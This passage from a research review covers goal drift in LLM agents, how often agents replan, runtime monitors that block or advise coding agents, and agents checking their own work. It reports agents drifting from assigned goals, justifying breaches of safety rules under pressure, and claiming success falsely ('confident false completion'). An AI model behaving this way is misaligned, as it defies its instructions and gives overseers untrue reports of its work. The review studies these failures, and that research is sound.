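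Each newer model then continued a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, adding ten quarters. The system prompt still told the agent to maximise profit and ignore emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady in their own runs, kept buying low-emission stocks and generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

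In one of these runs, Qwen3-235B wrote that a clean-energy holding reinforced "our commitment to sustainability" and that the fund's reputation was growing. The fund's instructions included no such commitment. The model apparently took it from GPT-4o mini's decisions and the favourable articles that followed them, much as the agent in the renaming example took consistency as its goal. A developer could create similar conditions by having a cheap model start a job and a better one finish it.

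All runs in this test continued from the same GPT-4o mini run. The ten random seeds varied only the stocks and messages that came afterwards, so a different bad run might have been easier or harder to recover from.

### Thinking on and off

Menon and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each with and without thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Differences in training therefore can't explain the results, as they could in a comparison of two different models.

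The comparison covers several situations besides the handover. In one, the agent had a temporary goal of cutting emissions for 16 or 32 quarters and then had to return to maximising profit. In another, it pursued profit for 15 quarters before Menon and colleagues rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. In a third, the goal was profit in the system prompt but low emissions in a user message.

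Outside the fund, they had agents order a hospital emergency queue so that insured patients came before uninsured ones, regardless of how ill anyone was. Drift is the share of pairs of one insured and one uninsured patient that are in the wrong order. With two insured and two uninsured patients, there are four such pairs, so one in the wrong order gives a score of 0.25. Reports of deaths and threats of bad publicity put the agents under pressure.

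| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue GPT-4o mini's drifted run | Thinking reduced drift, but recovery was usually incomplete | Thinking reduced drift, but recovery was usually incomplete |
| Return from its own temporary goal after 16 quarters | Little drift in either mode | Little drift with thinking, more without |
| Return from its own temporary goal after 32 quarters | Little drift in either mode | Notable drift in both modes |
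| Take over from GPT-4o mini after a 16-quarter temporary goal | Consistent recovery only with thinking | No clear benefit from thinking |
| Take over from GPT-4o mini after a 32-quarter temporary goal | No consistent recovery in either mode | No consistent recovery in either mode |
| Adopt a reversed goal | Switched in both modes | Switched with thinking, consistently failed without |
| Follow the system prompt against a user's message | Usually followed the user in both modes | Followed the system prompt more often with thinking |
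| Keep to the hospital's rule under pressure | Drifted only without thinking | Drifted only with thinking |

Thinking helped in about half of these cases, but the pattern differed between models. It made the clearest difference when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to adopt a reversed goal. Without thinking, the model kept ranking stocks by growth and buying the fastest growers, even though the prompt had changed. With thinking, it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate" and decided to sell all its high-emission stocks.

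This account of the past was wrong. The agent had done exactly what its earlier prompt required, but the new prompt had replaced the old one, so it had no record of the change. As with Reflexion's agent and the desk lamp, the mistaken explanation still led to the right plan. Comparing its holdings with its current instructions was enough to correct the agent's course.

The same model with thinking did not fully return to pursuing profit after 32 quarters of pursuing its temporary goal. The reversed prompt contained one goal, while the temporary-goal prompt contained two and a condition for switching between them. In the temporary-goal test, the history also agreed with part of the prompt, so the contradiction was less obvious. These differences could explain why thinking helped in one test and not the other, though Menon and colleagues didn't isolate their effects.

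In the hospital test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted with thinking but not without it. The assigned rule puts a critically ill patient behind a healthier one who has insurance, so thinking may have given the model more opportunity to object. Drifting counts as a failure on the drift score, although many people would prefer an agent that drifted from this rule. Menon and colleagues suggest that models' preferences about values may partly explain why the hospital results differed from the fund's. With only five runs per condition, the reversal could also be due to chance.

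A model's tendency to obey the system prompt over the user didn't predict its resistance to drift either. Qwen3-235B ranked just behind the two GPT-5 models at following the system prompt when a user contradicted it, yet it readily inherited GPT-4o mini's drift. Both modes of Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the user in such conflicts, but reliably adopted a reversed system prompt.

Most of these tests used ten seeds, and those with a 16-quarter temporary goal used five. With so few runs, we can notice when a model succeeds nearly every time in one mode and fails nearly every time in the other, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the reversed goal, but we can't conclude much about smaller differences. GPT-5.1, the most reliable model, ran only as a reasoning model, so we can't tell how much its thinking contributed.

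The experiment also didn't test a scheduled reflection step, which can direct the model to compare its past work with the request. The thinking it tested happens before every action and can be about anything, including which stock to buy next. The standard models also reasoned, because the fund's system prompt told every agent to reason out loud. The experiment therefore compared some reasoning with more reasoning, with no instruction to use the extra reasoning to check for drift.

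### Naming the right goal and keeping the wrong stocks

Menon and colleagues found that after a temporary goal ended, most of the newer models correctly identified which goal now applied. When these models took over GPT-4o mini's runs, they typically spent each new budget on profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o mini had already bought. In the renaming example, an agent that behaved this way would stop renaming options but leave the extra names it had already introduced.

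One run by Qwen3-235B shows how this can happen even when the model has all the relevant facts. Three quarters into the profit phase, it wrote that profit was its only objective and that emissions were not its responsibility. It identified two low-emission holdings as poor performers and "prime candidates for sale". It then decided not to sell them yet because it had received no explicit order to sell, and invested only its new money.

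Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt told the agent to keep its whole budget, including earlier investments, in stocks suited to the current phase. But the prompt described earlier investments as ones "that can be sold if no longer optimal", while the version with the goals reversed directly told the agent to sell its high-emission stocks. Qwen3-235B may have taken the wording as permission to sell, when Menon and colleagues meant it as a requirement.

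They tested a related ambiguity in the handover experiment by removing the sentence about using the whole budget, including earlier investments. GPT-5 mini had recovered consistently with the sentence but struggled without it. Most other models did about the same or slightly worse, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally better. So unclear instructions explain some of the unsold stock, especially for GPT-5 mini, but probably not all of it.

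*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes "commitment drift", where the goal is missing from the agent's later contexts, from "binding drift", where the goal and the things it applies to are both present but the model fails to connect them. Qwen3-235B's unsold stocks look more like a case of binding drift. A reflection that only restates the goal would do little for this agent, which had just stated it correctly but needed to apply it to each stock it already owned. The paper also warns against scoring agents by their own reports, and this agent illustrates the problem because it named the right goal while holding the wrong portfolio.

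### Evidence from other tasks and newer models

More reasoning can also help an agent justify leaving its instructions. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), by Jiang and Tang, studies agents that can't easily finish a task without breaking a safety rule. GPT-4o wrote elaborate justifications for breaking the rules, while Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, seemed to fail mainly because it was overloaded. Jiang and Tang conclude that reasoning ability speeds up violations. But they compare different models, which differ in much more than reasoning, so this is weaker evidence than switching one model's thinking on and off. GPT-4o mini did write something similar in the fund, however. It noted which stock had the highest expected growth, then bought a cleaner one because of criticism of the fund.

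Results from the fund may not carry over to other work. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents a constraint in the system prompt and pressured them to break it while they added features to software. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 were more likely to break constraints that conflicted with values such as security and privacy. Drift was also associated with pressure and accumulated context. GPT-5 mini had been one of the two steadiest models in the fund, so its results there were a poor guide to its behavior when coding. The review *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) adds that the field has no standard criterion for separating goal drift from reasonable adaptation, which makes results from different tasks hard to compare.

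The models that Menon and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have repeated their handover test on the leading models of late 2026. The closest later evidence comes from *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), in which agents built browser games from specifications of 2,500 to 5,100 words. The agents ran on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and averaged about 1,000 model calls per run. Judging from the development logs, they rarely lost track of the goal. This is encouraging for long runs, but nobody was pressing these agents to build something else, and they started from an empty folder rather than another agent's mistakes. Even the best of them scored only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether the game did what its specification required.

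## Does replanning correct the agent's course or destabilise it?

In the simulated fund, Qwen3-235B named the right goal but put off selling the stocks that didn't fit that goal. Replanning might have helped, because writing a plan makes a model turn its goal into actions. But an agent that keeps replanning may never finish any of its plans, and a new plan may be worse than the old one.

The best replanning frequency differed between studies. In one game, a model did best when it wrote a new plan every four steps, while in another, a trained model did best when it updated its plan after every step. When coding agents ran into trouble, advice about the next step helped more than a complete new plan. These results all concern task success. A study of web agents came closer to measuring task adherence by comparing the agents' plans with those of human experts. Replanning helped the agents finish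 more tasks but moved their plans further from the experts' plans.

### What a new plan costs

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, compare what an agent gains from a new plan with what it pays for one. At step t, the agent has a context c_t, which holds its recent observations and actions, and an existing plan p_{t−1}. It can keep that plan or write a new one, p_t. The expected gain from writing a new one is

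A_plan(c_t) = E[V(c_t, p_t) − V(c_t, p_{t−1})]

V is the reward the agent can expect from now on if it works from a given plan, and E is the average over the new plans the model might write. Suppose the old plan would earn 10 points and a new one is equally likely to earn 16 or 8. A new plan earns 12 points on average, so the expected gain from replanning is 2 points, even though there is a 50% chance that it leaves the agent worse off.

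The cost has three parts:

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

C_tokens is the length of the plan multiplied by a price per token. C_latency is the cost of the delay, which matters for a robot but is close to zero in a game that waits for the player's move. C_noise is the cost of instability, such as going back and forth between two subgoals:

C_noise = k_noise × f_p × (1 − Q_p)

Here f_p is how often the agent plans, Q_p is the average quality of its plans, and k_noise is a constant. If quality runs from 0 to 1, the last factor is 0.1 for an agent whose plans average 0.9 and 0.5 for one whose plans average 0.5. At the same planning frequency, the instability term is five times as large for the weaker planner. An agent should replan only when A_plan is greater than C_plan, so a weak planner should generally replan less often.

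No agent in the study calculates these quantities. Paglieri and colleagues can penalise agents for using tokens during training, but instability reduces the reward only if it lowers the game score. V should already include any reward the agent loses by wavering between plans, so adding C_noise may count that loss twice. The formula is probably more useful as a list of factors to weigh than as a sum a developer could calculate.

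Replanning tends to help more as the old plan goes out of date, a process Paglieri and colleagues call "plan drift". Unlike in goal drift, the goal stays the same while the plan stops fitting the situation. A broad plan lasts longer than a list of exact moves but gives less guidance. Plans also go out of date faster when the model that wrote them is inaccurate or the environment changes quickly.

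V includes only what the environment rewards. If the reward is for passing tests, an agent could follow this theory perfectly and still have no reason to prefer the plan that matches the request.

### Planning every few steps

Paglieri and colleagues tested planning frequency with Llama-3.3-70B, which had no extra training for the tasks. In Crafter, a survival game resembling Minecraft, the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights off creatures. In a graph-search task, it moves between numbered points to reach a target but can see only the connections near its current position. The model played 100 games at each setting, from never planning to planning at every step. The Crafter results include these three settings:

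| How often the model planned | Average reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning every four steps raised the reward by about 10%, but the model wrote about 20 times as much text. Planning at every step more than tripled that amount of text and lost most of the gain in reward.

Planning at an intermediate frequency also worked best in the graph search. As a sign of instability, Paglieri and colleagues counted how often the agent returned to where it had been two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step backtracked most and reached its target less often than agents that planned at moderate intervals. The researchers suggest that it kept changing its plan. The agent that never planned also backtracked a lot, so having a plan seems to have steadied the search.

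Backtracking doesn't prove that changes of plan caused the failures. Frequent planning also fills the context with text that can distract a model, as Paglieri and colleagues acknowledge. The prompt may also have contributed, because its instructions whenever a plan was due were to review the previous plan and then make a plan for completing the task, with no mention of keeping the old plan. The experiment therefore tested compulsory replanning, which is probably less stable than a review that can end with no change.

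Prompting models to decide when to plan didn't work well. When Paglieri and colleagues told models to plan "only when necessary", the models often planned at every step or not at all.

The best planning frequency also varied between models. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, did much worse in Crafter as it planned more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in the graph search when it planned repeatedly than when it planned once at the start or never, perhaps because the task was easy enough to solve without a plan. It also did badly in Crafter when it planned at every step, though this was partly because it confused the plan marker with markers it had learned to use for its private reasoning. Paglieri and colleagues describe a consistent trend in which agents do best at an intermediate frequency, but these exceptions mean that planning every four steps is not a reliable rule.

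### Updating the plan at every step

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in *PilotRL*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to both write plans and carry them out. After each action, the model reads the task, the record so far and its current plan. It then revises later steps if necessary, but doesn't change those it has already reached.

They tested how often this agent should update its plan in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms where the agent follows instructions to find and handle objects. Their training data came from four other sets of tasks.

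| How often the agent updated its plan | Success | Average steps taken |
|---|---|---|
| Every 5 steps | 53.28% | 24.5 |
| Every 2 steps | 62.57% | 18.2 |
| Every step | 68.24% | 15.8 |

Updating the plan at every step beat updating it every five steps by 14.96 percentage points. It also shortened the runs, which could make up for some of the extra planning. Lu and colleagues think that frequent updates let the agent correct an error before it leads to more errors.

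The success figures may exaggerate the difference. The 68.24% matches this agent's BabyAI score in the main results, which combines task completion with efficiency. If the frequency test used the same measure, an agent that took a roundabout route would score lower even if it carried out the instruction. DeepSeek-V3, which did the scoring, is a smaller concern because it agreed with human experts about 98% of the time on small samples.

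### Why the two tests disagree

Training probably explains part of the difference. Both studies used the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, which did worse with frequent planning before training and better with it after Lu and colleagues had trained it. They trained the agent with plan updates at every step, so their test comparing this with updates every five steps probably favours the frequency it was trained on.

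Paglieri and colleagues have more direct evidence that training changes the value of planning. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate 1,024 games played by the larger Llama model, which had planned every 2 to 12 steps. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, letting it decide when to plan. After both stages, the planning agent scored 0.387 in Crafter, compared with 0.298 for an agent trained the same way without plans. With reinforcement learning alone, planning lowered the score from 0.274 to 0.210.

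The trained 8B agent's score of 0.387 is slightly above the untrained 70B model's best, and it wrote 85% fewer tokens. This shows that a developer can train a small model to plan with few tokens. But the two agents differed in both size and training, so we can't tell from this comparison whether choosing when to plan beats planning at a fixed interval. Testing that would have required a trained 8B agent that planned every four steps.

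The effect of replanning also depends on the kind of plan. Lu and colleagues' plans recommend a specific action for each coming step, so one unexpected wall or closed door can make the remaining steps useless. The Crafter frequency test instead prompted the agent for a high-level plan. Under Paglieri and colleagues' own account of plan drift, detailed plans should need more frequent updates. Revising the remaining steps of a plan may also destabilise the agent less than rewriting the whole plan.

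But training can't be the only cause. Without any training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.46% on BabyAI with Lu and colleagues' planning design and 47.36% with ReAct, a standard method in which the model reasons briefly before it acts. This comparison tests the design of the method rather than how often the agent plans. The studies also define planning differently. Paglieri and colleagues count ReAct as planning at every step, while Lu and colleagues count it as having no overall plan.

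A better experiment would train copies of one model to plan at different intervals, then test each copy at every interval in both games. Neither study did this. For now, the results suggest that an untrained agent with broad plans should revise them occasionally, but an agent trained to maintain a detailed plan can benefit from revising it constantly.

Training an agent to use plans may also let a person redirect it. When Paglieri and colleagues wrote the plans themselves, their trained agent followed them more reliably than the untrained one did. With these plans, the trained agent eventually collected diamonds, the hardest achievement in Crafter, which it never managed on its own. This took about 20 attempts, but in this case a new plan did bring an agent closer to what a person wanted.

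### Intervening only at signs of trouble

An alternative to a fixed schedule is to step in when something goes wrong. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, built a system for this called LivePlan. They include the researchers who had earlier tried repeating a coding agent's plan every five steps. LivePlan works as follows:

1. The agent proposes its next action.
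2. Before the action runs, a program adds it to a graph of the agent's actions and a list of the work phases it has gone through, such as patching and validating.
3. The program checks fixed rules. Some detect serious problems, such as patching before finding the relevant code, submitting an untested patch or going round in circles. Others detect possible waste, such as spending seven steps in a row on the same phase.
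4. If no rule applies, the action runs as usual.
5. If a rule applies, the agent gets advice. This comes from a second language model if at least five steps have passed since that model last gave any, and is otherwise a standard message.
6. For a serious problem, the program blocks the action, up to five times in a row. For possible waste, it lets the action run and adds the advice afterwards.

The adviser reads the issue the agent is supposed to fix, the agent's recent steps and the previous advice. It recommends only the next step, so the agent keeps the rest of its approach. Liu and colleagues argue that a model asked for corrections has a reason to find something to correct, so fixed rules determine when the adviser is called.

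The researchers tested LivePlan on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software issues meant to be harder than SWE-bench Verified and less likely to appear in models' training data. They compared it with three other ways of intervening. The first, SAGE, lets the agent finish a run, shows the adviser the record without revealing whether the run succeeded, and has the agent start again with a new plan. The second calls the adviser every five steps. The third uses LivePlan's rules but sends only standard messages.

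| Intervention | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.76% | 13.17% | 52.5% |
| Whole new plan and a second run | 18.79% | 18.18% | 50.38% |
| Standard messages when a rule applies | 25.00% | 18.94% | 54.17% |
| Advice every five steps | 28.79% | 26.14% | 54.54% |
| Advice when a rule applies (LivePlan) | 34.09% | 28.41% | 57.95% |

LivePlan did best with all three models. The whole new plan helped Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered the scores of the other two. It was also the most expensive method for every model, because the agent had to do the task twice.

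LivePlan calls its adviser when a rule applies, which happened at least once in 93.9% of DeepSeek-V3's runs and 83.3% of MiniMax-M2.5's. Within each run, however, it intervened less often than the five-step schedule. MiniMax-M2.5 received advice an average of 1.47 times per run from LivePlan and 7.38 times on the schedule.

LivePlan differed from the schedule in more than timing. It could also block actions, and its adviser received a hint about which problem the rules had detected. The experiment therefore supports LivePlan as a whole over periodic advice, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better timing.

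### A missing file and late advice

Two failures show how an intervention can take an agent off course. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash had fixed an issue in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, without help. For the second run, the adviser wrote a new plan telling the agent to write a piece of code called `CallbackBase` in a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and stopped without producing a patch.

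The agent could have concluded from the missing file that the plan was wrong. Liu and colleagues say the weaker models often couldn't question such precise instructions and followed them faithfully. Here too, high plan adherence is bad for the user. A vaguer plan would have left the agent free to look for the right file.

The other failure involved DeepSeek-V3, a task from the Open Library website's code, and an adviser that stepped in every five steps. After step 5, the adviser told the agent to keep looking for the bug. At step 10, the agent opened the exact code that contained the bug, but the adviser wrongly decided that it hadn't found the bug and told it to explore further. The adviser suggested a patch after step 15, but by then the agent had decided to finish, and it submitted its work with the issue unresolved.

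Liu and colleagues present this as a problem of late feedback. The schedule did make it worse, since five steps passed before the adviser could correct itself. But the adviser's original mistake was an error of judgement, made just after the agent had found the bug. Calling the adviser by a rule instead of on a schedule could have produced the same bad advice.

In a more successful case, also from Ansible, DeepSeek-V3 wrote an incomplete patch and then got stuck in testing. Without LivePlan, it kept writing test scripts that failed for unrelated reasons, and the run ended unsuccessfully at step 55. In the LivePlan run, a rule detected the prolonged testing at step 22. The adviser told the agent to leave the tests and re-examine the main logic, and the agent submitted a working patch at step 33. The adviser did return the agent to the issue, although the rule that triggered it detected only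 that testing had gone on too long.

### Rescued failures and spoiled successes

As with self-correction, an intervention can fix a run that would have failed or cause a failure in one that would have succeeded. Liu and colleagues counted both outcomes by comparing each method with the unaided runs, but only on tasks where the method intervened.

| Intervention | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
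|---|---|---|---|
| Whole new plan | 19 gained, 26 lost | 28 gained, 12 lost | 16 gained, 22 lost |
| Standard messages | 25 gained, 16 lost | 28 gained, 13 lost | 15 gained, 15 lost |
| Advice every five steps | 35 gained, 16 lost | 42 gained, 11 lost | 22 gained, 17 lost |
| LivePlan | 33 gained, 2 lost | 38 gained, 2 lost | 21 gained, 7 lost |

With every model, periodic advice turned slightly more failures into successes than LivePlan did. LivePlan still did better overall because it turned far fewer successes into failures. This suggests that selective intervention helps mainly by not disrupting runs that are already going well.

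The whole new plan also had the most room to help where the unaided agent was weakest. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved only 13.17% of the tasks by itself, so the new plan could spoil few successes. MiniMax-M2.5 solved more than half by itself, and with the new plan it failed more of those tasks than it newly solved. But this can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 also had a low starting score and still did worse with the new plan.

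Chance accounts for some of these changes. When Liu and colleagues ran the unaided DeepSeek-V3 agent twice, about 16% of the tasks, or roughly 42, had different results. The whole new plan changed the results of 45 tasks. A rerun without a new plan could have changed nearly as many, although it might not have produced more new failures than new successes.

Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks that had the same result in both unaided runs. Of 222 such tasks, DeepSeek-V3 solved 44 by itself, 37 with a whole new plan, 53 with periodic advice and 60 with LivePlan. The ranking was the same as before, but the gaps were smaller. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, LivePlan's lead over periodic advice shrank to one task, 40 to 39.

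This check reduces the role of chance but doesn't eliminate it, because the unaided agent might complete a task on a third try after failing it twice. A third unaided run on the same tasks would show how many of the gains came from the advice. Still, LivePlan's lead over the unaided agent is unlikely to be luck, because it is large and consistent across models.

### A stronger adviser and a narrow idea of drift

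In all these runs, the adviser was a stronger model than the agent. GPT-5.2-Codex advised DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and MiniMax-M3 advised MiniMax-M2.5. Liu and colleagues consider this necessary because an adviser no better than the agent would have little to add. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents that replan by themselves, as most do.

The runs with standard messages come closer, because no second model was involved. A program detected the problem, and the agent had to work out what to do. On the tasks with stable results, DeepSeek-V3 gained one task with these messages, MiniMax-M2.5 gained none, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained eight. Telling an agent that it is stuck apparently helps much less than giving it a good suggestion from a better model.

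Correct advice can fail too. In one run, MiniMax-M2.5 received correct advice about all five parts of a fix. It made some of the changes, undid one it later decided was a mistake, and submitted an incomplete patch. In a run without advice, the same model spent longer reading the code and solved the issue. The rule had treated that long search as a sign of trouble, but the agent apparently needed it.

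LivePlan also defines drift much more narrowly than departure from the request. Its rules check whether the agent follows the expected phases of bug fixing and avoids loops, so, like the plan-compliance score described earlier, they don't distinguish an agent that makes one rename from an agent that makes six.

The adviser could notice the extra renames because it reads the user's issue. But it sees the agent's work only after a rule has detected a different problem, and an agent that does the wrong job efficiently may never trigger a rule. Liu and colleagues also found cases where the advice led an agent to work on secondary matters, such as setting up its computer.

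### New plans that work better but match less well

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compared agents' plans with human ones on 104 live-website tasks. One example was finding the GameStop nearest to a given postcode, looking up its opening hours and setting it as the user's home store. Experts had marked the essential stages of each task, and the researchers turned these into short plans.

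The main agent used GPT-5 nano, a small model. It planned subgoals and tried to complete them one at a time. If it repeatedly failed at one, it could replan once. The replanning prompt included the original task, a description of the failure and a question about whether the old plan was salvageable. If it was, the model listed only the remaining steps. Otherwise, it wrote a complete new plan.

The agents wrote plans in either ordinary English or PDDL, a formal language for describing plans. Replanning clearly raised both the share of subgoals completed and the share of tasks that a language model judged successful. Aghzal and colleagues think the agents wrote more workable plans once they had explored the site. But the new plans matched the human ones less closely than the original plans did.

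| Comparison with the human plan | English: before | English: after | PDDL: before | PDDL: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps that the plan matched exactly | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Human steps missing from the plan | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Agent's steps with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 35.0% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

Missing PDDL steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. This looks worrying because a missing step could mean that the agent had dropped part of the request. For example, an agent might have found the shop's opening hours but no longer planned to set the shop as the home store.

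The rise in missing steps may come from how the plans were compared. The prompt told the model to leave out completed steps when it continued an old plan. If the researchers compared only the new list with the full human plan, they would have counted finished work as missing. The English plans didn't show the same rise, but that agent may have chosen more often to start over instead of continuing an old plan. Comparing the completed and new steps together against the human plan would be more informative.

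The human plan is also only one way to carry out the request. An extra step may be a sensible response to a pop-up the expert never saw, and splitting one human step into several lowers the exact-match score without changing the task. So the lower scores don't show that replanning made agents disobey, though they do show that higher success after replanning is weak evidence of a closer match to an expert's understanding of the task.

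Many failures had little to do with planning. Even with the human plans, the agent completed only 36.4% of tasks. About a third of its actions had no effect on the page, and 16.7% took it outside the assigned website. A new plan can't do much to fix errors like these. Paglieri and colleagues saw something similar in Crafter, where their trained agent wrote a sound plan to make an item but failed because it hadn't checked that a furnace was nearby.

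### Repair, replan or stop

An agent that runs into trouble can keep its plan, repair part of it, write a new one or stop. The cost model covers only the choice between the old plan and a new one, but the same reasoning extends to partial repairs and stopping. For each option, the agent would estimate the value of the likely result and subtract the cost of the change, then choose the option with the highest total.

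Suppose an agent earns 100 points for finishing its task, and its current plan has a 30% chance of success. The agent loses 5 points if it repairs the plan, which raises the chance to 50%, and 20 points if it writes a new one, which raises the chance to 60%. The expected score is 30 points for keeping the plan, 45 for repairing it and 40 for replacing it, so the agent should repair it. It should write a new plan only if the chance of success would be more than 15 percentage points higher than with a repair, because it loses 15 more points by replacing the plan.

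Stopping also has value, say 10 points, because the user may be able to clear up the problem or take over. If the chances of success fall to 5% with the current plan, 10% with a repair and 25% with a new plan, each option is worth only 5 points after deducting points for any change of plan, so the agent should stop. It should stop more readily when mistakes are hard to reverse, because carrying on then risks damage as well as wasted effort.

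The coding results give some support to trying a repair first. LivePlan's next-step advice, a kind of repair, beat the whole new plan with all three models. The comparison isn't exact, because the new plan also came with a fresh start. The web agents could continue or start again, but they couldn't ask the user. Aghzal and colleagues recommend letting agents report uncertainty or ask for clarification, whereas current designs make them choose an action at every step.

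These calculations depend on the agent's estimates of its chances of succeeding and on what it counts as success. An agent that has misread the request will judge both a repair to its plan and a new plan against that misreading.

An agent that returns to the right goal still has to deal with the results of its earlier actions, such as the unsold stocks in the simulated fund. In Lu and colleagues' design, an update changes only the remaining steps, so the agent would have to add a step to undo its earlier mistakes.

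## Can an agent tell whether it has done what was asked?

In most designs, the agent decides when its work is finished. Models often miss mistakes in their own reasoning, and an agent that has misread its task will usually write checks based on the same misreading, so the work seems right when it passes them.

In one large set of coding runs, agents that failed checked their work as often as those that succeeded. Correct tests written by someone else didn't always help, because some agents satisfied the tests but left out what the user had asked for. A separate judge may do better, though there is little evidence for this, and it can catch a misreading only if it is told what the user originally wanted. Most of these studies measure task success, but an experiment that required agents to deliver a reusable library comes closer to measuring task adherence.

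### Checks that share the misreading

In the renaming example, an agent that thinks its goal is to make the options consistent might write a test that checks whether every option's name includes its unit. The test fails at first because only `timeout_s` does, so the agent renames the other five options and the test passes. The agent now knows that every name includes its unit, but it still doesn't know whether the user wanted those five changes.

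Bayes' rule shows why. After a check passes, the odds that the agent read the request correctly are

odds after = odds before × P(pass | right reading) ÷ P(pass | misreading)

Suppose an agent reads 70% of requests correctly, so the odds that it has read a given request correctly are 7 to 3. If it writes its checks from its own reading, its work passes about equally often whether that reading is right or wrong, so a pass leaves the odds at about 7 to 3. Now suppose someone else writes a check from the request itself, and it passes 90% of correct jobs but only 30% of misread ones. A pass then raises the odds to 7 to 1.

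Park (2026), in *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, describes results much like the first case. Terminal-Bench has agents carry out difficult computer tasks, then copies their files to a separate environment for grading. The first release of version 3.0 had 74 tasks, and the best agent completed 34.4% of them. Park works at Turing, which builds data for training and evaluating AI models and is one of the benchmark's sponsors. Turing tested agents on 45 hard tasks from its own set, which it considers about as difficult as the official ones. It ran ten combinations of model and agent program eight times on each task and attributed 2,980 failures to the agents.

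By Turing's count, 65.4% of those failures ended in "confident false completion", in which the agent ran its own checks, took them as passing and declared success. The agents' behaviour gave little warning of failure:

| What the agent did | Runs that passed | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a check | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Claimed success | 80.6% | 84.3% |
| Hedged or admitted a gap | 7.1% | 3.7% |

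Under the formula, a claim of success very slightly lowers the odds that the work was right, multiplying them by 80.6/84.3, or about 0.96. Agents that admitted doubt were more likely to be right than those that claimed success, but few admitted any.

In one task, the agent had to produce a forecast whose error stayed below a stated limit. It reported "2,400 rows, no nulls, sensible levels", all of which was true, but it never calculated the error. Rereading the request would have shown it what to check. In another task, the agent ran its program 100 times to show that the output never changed, but it divided the work the same way each time. The output changed when the grader divided the work differently.

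Checking may still be useful despite these figures. They measure only whether an agent ran any check, however poor, so an agent that found and fixed a bug this way counts the same as one whose check found nothing. They also combine ten configurations of very different ability, which could hide a relationship between checking and success within any one configuration.

Turing also attributed 38.4% of the failures to misreading the problem, but this figure mostly reflects which tasks Turing chose, not how often agents misread requests. Turing labelled each failure by the kind of trap its task was reviewed for. Each task seems to have one main label, since the four main categories cover 18, 13, 10 and 4 tasks, which add up to the full set of 45. The misreading tasks make up 40% of the set, close to their 38.4% share of the failures.

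Some apparent misreadings may also come from faulty instructions. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench fixed 19 tasks that were unreliable or badly specified. Turing's own tasks could have similar problems, and the company has some commercial interest in finding failures that better data might fix. The rates of checking and claimed success are more reliable, because they come from the agents' commands and final messages.

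### More tests, similar results

If an agent's tests mostly repeat its own reading of a task, writing more of them shouldn't help much. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that models that wrote more tests didn't generally solve more of the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

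Chen and colleagues then told two models to write new test files and two others not to:

| Model | New instruction | Issues where test-writing changed as intended | Solved before | Solved after | Change in text read by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
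| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in issues solved was statistically significant. The tests may still have been useful, since the result for Kimi K2 Thinking is compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Each condition had only one run per issue, and the "before" results came from public runs, some of which used a different version of the agent program. The agents could also still run the project's existing tests or try out code with a quick command. The experiment therefore suggests only that extra test files add little, not that checking in general does.

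The contents of the files may explain this. All five models that wrote enough tests to compare wrote more lines that printed a value than lines that checked one automatically. When an agent prints a value, it has to use its own understanding of the issue to decide whether the value is right.

The automatic checks may be wrong too. *REAgent* (2026) counted a set of model-written tests as correct if it reproduced the original bug and passed once the benchmark's reference fix was applied. Only 12.97% of tests that a model wrote without further guidance met this standard. When the system first worked out the issue's requirements, 23% to 46% did. Understanding the request better apparently leads to better tests, but most were still wrong.

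### Passing the tests without delivering the library

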